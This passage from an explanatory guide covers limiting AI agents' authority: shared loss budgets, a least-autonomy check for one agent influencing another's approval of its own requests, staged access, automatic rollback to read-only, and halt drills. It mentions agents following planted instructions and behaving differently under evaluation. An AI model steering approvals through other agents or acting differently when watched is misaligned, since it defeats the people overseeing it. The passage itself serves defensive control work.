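With only individual limits, the agents exceeded the company's tolerance in all 300 simulated runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With a thousand agents, the factor was 48. With the shared budget, they never exceeded the tolerance. By the rule of three, 300 runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 1%, and the researchers' slightly different method puts the limit at 1.3%. A circuit breaker, which stops all the agents once losses reach the tolerance, worked less well because it reacts to losses that have already happened.

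The budget depends on correct prices. When the prices were half what they should have been, losses exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs. A shared cause can make every loss larger as well as more frequent. When the price alert also made purchases harder to recover, cutting the average share recovered from 75% to 25%, losses exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs. Raising the prices during the rush helped only if the program detected the change almost at once.

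Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also examined records of agents on public benchmarks to see whether agents do act alike. When agents with different tasks met the same planted instruction, an average of 84% took the same outside action. The shop therefore shouldn't treat its 30 agents as 30 separate hijacking risks.

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) used the term earlier, for military agents. It gives each action an irreversibility score between 0 and 1, and the agent must get fresh authorisation from a person once the running total reaches a limit set by the commander. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler consider simply adding the scores adequate for a few agents that people supervise closely, but not for large groups whose losses are linked.

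Elastic least privilege charges one agent for the access it holds, whereas this budget limits the combined losses from all the agents' actions. The shop may not need to charge for each repair, because its repairs are few and similar. A rule that agents may change at most three services at a time would prevent the mass rollback. Either limit could delay repairs in a widespread outage, when many services need them at once and the budget is most likely to run out. In the simulation, the budget let through only 14% of the purchases during the rush, and ordinary purchases afterwards had to wait until it refilled. An engineer should therefore be able to authorise more repairs, with a record of each one. Deleting the order database should stay forbidden however much of the budget is left, since a budget large enough to allow it would be too large to limit anything else.

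### Authority that agents gain from each other

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) offers a way to find the harmful combinations of permissions that reviewers miss when they examine one identity at a time. Least autonomy extends the review to what an agent could cause through other agents.

The method arranges a company's resources in a tree that runs from the whole company through divisions and teams to single resources. The distance between two actions on different resources is:

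distance = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

*D* is the depth of the smallest part of the tree that contains both resources, counting the whole company as 0. *F* runs from 1 to 2 and is higher for sensitive resources. If the resources share only the company level, the distance is *F*/2, and each further level they share divides it by four. Parisel calls this distance a blast radius, but it measures how widely an agent's powers are spread, not how much harm they could do.

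One agent can influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can communicate directly. The method counts the influence only if the distance between their relevant actions reaches a threshold, *θ*. An agent's effective autonomy is then everything it can do itself, plus everything that can be done by the agents it influences, directly or through others. A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

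- no agent's effective autonomy includes two actions further apart than a second limit, *τ*
- the company has explicitly allowed every influence that the method counts
- no agents can together get around an approval, or join areas that the company wants to keep separate

In Parisel's invented company, *θ* is about 0.22, the distance between sensitive resources in finance and engineering, and *τ* is 0.5. One agent requests releases and another approves them. Neither comes close to *τ*, but the requesting agent can write to the evidence queue that the approving agent reads. It can therefore influence the decision on its own request, so the pair fails the third condition. The shop would create the same problem if it let a second agent approve rollbacks based on notes written by `checkout-repair`. Checking each agent's permissions separately would not reveal this problem.

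The theory helps much less with the shop's largest loss. Reading the order database and deleting it are actions on the same resource, so the distance between them is zero, and an agent with only those two permissions would easily satisfy the first condition. Parisel acknowledges that the method ignores how severe an operation is and doesn't cover availability or financial loss.

The definition of influence has another gap when two agents share only a file or a queue. The method compares what one can write with what the other can read, but ignores what the other can change. The shop's reading agent passes a short form to the acting agent, so the acting agent's power to roll back checkout would not affect whether the influence counts. The shop can avoid this by listing the two as agents that communicate directly, because the method then considers all their actions.

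Parisel hasn't tested the method on a real company, and the method needs an accurate map of resources and approvals. It is mainly useful for checking the design, and the shop can repeat the check whenever it adds an agent or a permission. A shared budget limits losses while agents are running, but it can't detect that an agent can influence the approval of its own requests.

### Widening the grant in stages

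In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and government agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommend increasing an agent's access and independence gradually and reducing them after failures. They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency.

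The full operator option clearly goes against that advice. Limited repair is a closer case, because its actions are reversible but checkout is not a low-risk system for a shop. Following the guidance strictly would cost this shop about $2.1 million a year, the difference between limited repair and read-only access. That seems too cautious if reliable limits keep each mistake small, but reasonable if an organisation hasn't tested its limits.

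The guidance doesn't specify how much evidence each step needs, but the shop can work this out from its calculation. With 25 incidents a month, it might use these stages, each lasting 50 incidents or about two months:

| Stage | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Shadow running | Reads live data and records the repair it would make, which the engineer doesn't see until the incident is over |
| Proposals | Suggests a repair, which the engineer carries out or rejects |
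| Approved actions | Carries out a repair after the engineer approves it |
| One unattended action | Runs more copies of checkout by itself, in office hours only |
| Wider hours and actions | Does the same at night, then adds restarts, then the return to previous settings |

One wrong repair in 50 incidents gives an upper limit of about 9% on the error rate, well below the 37% at which read-only access would be better. Srivastava advises fixing the acceptable rate before the test and comparing it with this upper limit, not with the 2% observed. Otherwise, a team that wants to move to the next stage can always choose a standard its agent has already met. The permission for each stage should also expire, so that someone has to renew it.

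Shadow running takes little effort, but it can't show how the system would have responded to the agent's repair, because the engineer made a different one. It also can't show how the agent reacts when a restart times out, though the shop can test that on a copy of the system. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated, so even after these tests, the first unattended actions should be ones that do little damage if they go wrong.

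Total downtime shows whether the grant is worthwhile. Three other counts help the shop decide which way to adjust it:

- **False denials** are refusals of repairs that an engineer then carried out anyway. If they keep occurring for the same action, the grant is probably too narrow.
- **Forbidden attempts** are requests for actions the agent may never take. One may be a misunderstanding, but several of the same kind suggest a bad instruction, a hijacking or a change in the model. A count of zero is reassuring only if the shop has checked that the log records such attempts, for example by making one itself.
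- **Escalations** are incidents the agent hands to a person. A fall may mean that it is solving more of them, or that it has stopped recognising the ones it can't solve, so the shop should read this figure alongside the rate of wrong repairs.

An engineer should look at individual cases as well as totals. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* recommends prioritizing incidents in which a safeguard was triggered or a reviewer refused an action. With six incidents a week, the shop can probably review them all.

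### Taking authority back

A person should decide when to widen an agent's permissions, but narrowing them should be automatic. The same guidance recommends rules that restrict permissions as soon as the agent behaves unexpectedly. The shop could have the agent return to read-only access if it attempts a forbidden action or makes a second wrong repair in a week, and stay there until someone has investigated. Going back to read-only costs about $43,000 a week in longer outages, roughly as much as two wrong repairs, so the shop can afford to do it on suspicion, as long as the engineer on call knows at once that the agent has stopped making repairs.

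A new model is another reason to narrow the grant, because the existing record shows only how the old one behaved. Srivastava proposes a register that lists the components each piece of evidence depends on and rates each component as critical, relevant or peripheral. A major change to a critical component invalidates the evidence. If the component is relevant, the organisation has to repeat the test, and if it is peripheral, someone only has to confirm that the evidence still holds.

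The agent's error rate depends heavily on the model, so the shop starts each new model at shadow running again, perhaps with fewer incidents per stage. The shop also tried the agent's credential on a test copy of the order database and confirmed that the credential can't delete it. That result holds for any model until someone changes the permissions, so limits by design become more valuable as providers replace models more often.

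Nobody has tested the register, and it doesn't account for many small changes that add up to a large one. It also works only if the shop knows when the model changes. If the provider can update the model without notice, the shop should ask for a fixed version or run a standard set of past incidents every week to detect changes in its behavior.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models acted without authorisation, and is still developing formal guidance. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agency wants organisations to be able to halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its network access and its connection to the model. The NCSC also advises them to reassess regularly whether an agent's autonomy still matches the risk they are willing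 to take. In the United States, NIST is preparing security controls for AI systems and has proposed separate sets for single agents and groups of agents.

The shop could rehearse a halt every quarter on a test copy, while the agent is halfway through restarting the checkout service:

1. An engineer who wasn't told in advance gives the order to stop.
2. The shop disables the agent's identity, cancels its leases and cuts its connection to the model.
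3. Someone uses the old credentials to attempt a harmless change, and records how long the system keeps accepting them.
4. The engineer finds out which copies of checkout the agent had already restarted, and finishes or reverses the work.
5. The engineer repairs the original fault without the agent.

If the credentials still work after 90 seconds, the shop should try to shorten the delay. The last step is easy to skip and may matter most after a year or two, when the agent handles most incidents and the engineers have had little practice. If they have become much slower at repairing checkout by hand, withdrawing the agent will be more disruptive than the shop assumed, and the shop will hesitate to withdraw it when it should.
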